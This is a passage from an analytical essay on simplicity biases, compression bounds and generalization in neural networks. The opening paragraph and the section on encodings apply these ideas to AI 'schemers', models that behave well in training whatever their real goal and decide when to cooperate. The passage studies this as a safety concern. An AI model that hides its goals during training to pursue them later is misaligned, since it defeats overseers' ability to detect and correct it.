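An experiment by Langosco and colleagues came up in the same discussion. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. The reply was that this AI was far too simple to scheme. An AI that could scheme would have collected the coin in every training episode, whatever its goal, so adding episodes with the coin moved would not have removed schemers from the candidates.

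A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* objected more broadly that, under almost any way of describing the possible goals, only a tiny share are friendly to people. The essay's author replied that this counts descriptions rather than goals, and that the argument needs a reason to treat the descriptions alike. The author's example was that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution can readily favor legs. The author still accepts that counts provide some evidence, but less the further the counting is from how training works.

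Counting the candidates can provide some evidence. If we know that some candidates would behave badly in use, we have a reason to test for them, and knowing that there are many kinds strengthens that reason. But a count does not give us a probability until someone estimates how strongly training favors one kind over another.

### A soft preference for simple functions

The missing weights could come from a preference for simplicity. Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias, which keeps every function in the class but favors some over others. In the polynomial he used to reproduce benign interpolation, the penalty for giving xʲ a coefficient of wⱼ is γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well at every sample size as a quadratic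 or an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial.

A soft preference for symmetry can also replace a fixed rule. Wilson describes networks that merely favored answers consistent with rotating the input. They did as well on molecules as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

Wilson connects this preference to the bound on a network's true error that is calculated from its training error and the length of its description. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. No general method can compute it, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to show, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90%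 for guessing.

The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones, unlike capacity bounds. Describing 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them all will almost never compress below that size. With 50,000 examples, the bound on its error is then above 100%, which guarantees nothing. If a network fits the real labels and compresses to a much smaller size, the same formula gives a useful limit on its error.

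### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class, not of the functions in it. Suppose a class contains only two functions, each a patternless table of a million yes/no answers. The class is tiny even though both functions are complex. If one of the two is the true rule, 530 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that any function in the class that fits them has an error of at most 1%. The length of the tables does not matter because the examples only have to separate two possibilities.

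Newer explanations of deep learning appeal instead to properties of the learned function, such as smoothness, small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking these properties to good prediction. They argue that calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

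Wilson's best reply is the compression bound, which applies to the particular network that training returns. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, and that this is an assumption about the problem. Both points are correct. Once we have a network that fits the data and compresses well, the guarantee holds for new inputs from the same source, without requiring the world to be simple. But the bound doesn't explain why such a network exists or why training finds it.

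The proof also shows that short descriptions help because few functions can have them. At most 2ᵏ functions can have descriptions of exactly k bits, so there are few bad functions with short descriptions that could fit the data by luck. A function gets the guarantee because it belongs to a small group that we specified in advance, and the guarantee would be just as strong if we had given the short descriptions to complicated functions. This supports the claim that theorems give stronger guarantees for small classes, but it also means that a class of any size can offer a useful guarantee for some of its members.

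If a tenth of all yes/no labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier will disagree with a tenth of new labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its true error must be at least ten percentage points, however many examples there are. The compression bound on this gap never falls below about 40 points, because the network's description has to record which labels are wrong, and that takes about 0.47 bits per example. The bound therefore cannot explain why a network that fits noisy labels may still predict well.

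### How simplicity depends on the encoding

The length of a function's description depends on the language. In the lamp example, "never on" takes four symbols in the original language and one symbol once the language includes OFF. Goodman's "grue" raised the same problem for ordinary words. Any function has a one-symbol name in some language, so Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which functions are simple holds in every encoding.

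Choosing the language after training would make the compression bound meaningless. If we trained a network on 50,000 examples and then invented a language that describes it in a single bit, the formula would appear to limit its excess error to 0.7 percentage points with 99% probability, even if the network had only memorized the data.

If we fix the language in advance, modest differences between languages may not matter much. Any program in one general-purpose language will run in another if we add a translator. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching languages lengthens a function's shortest description by at most 1,000 bits. For a network that compresses to 8,000 bits, those extra 1,000 bits would raise the limit on excess error only from 23.6 to 25.0 percentage points. The choice of language matters more when the descriptions are short or differ by only a few bits.

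Arguments about the simplicity of schemers face this problem. Carlsmith explains that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Almost any goal can motivate a schemer, so a schemer's goal can be very simple, while a non-schemer needs one that matches what training rewards. But suppose the network already represents a million concepts, including what its trainers want. Twenty bits are enough to point to any of them, so the simpler goal may take no less code to specify, and the schemer still needs extra reasoning to decide when to cooperate. In a language without those concepts, the simpler goal could take much less code. We would have to know how the network stores concepts and goals to tell which description is relevant.

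### Why simple functions might predict well

Wilson's explanation holds only if real data have simple patterns and networks are biased toward them. He cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found that networks, especially large transformers, tend to be biased toward functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real-world data tend to have low complexity too. This match could explain why one kind of network works on many different problems.

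Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons for such a match. The world itself might be simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. If the success of machine learning is our evidence that the world is simple, we can't use the world's simplicity to explain that success. People might also create some of the simplicity when they choose what to measure and how to sort it into data sets, although this explanation works less well for text merely collected from the internet.

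The most testable proposals concern particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks succeed on photographs because natural images share specific statistical patterns that the networks are well suited to finding. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.
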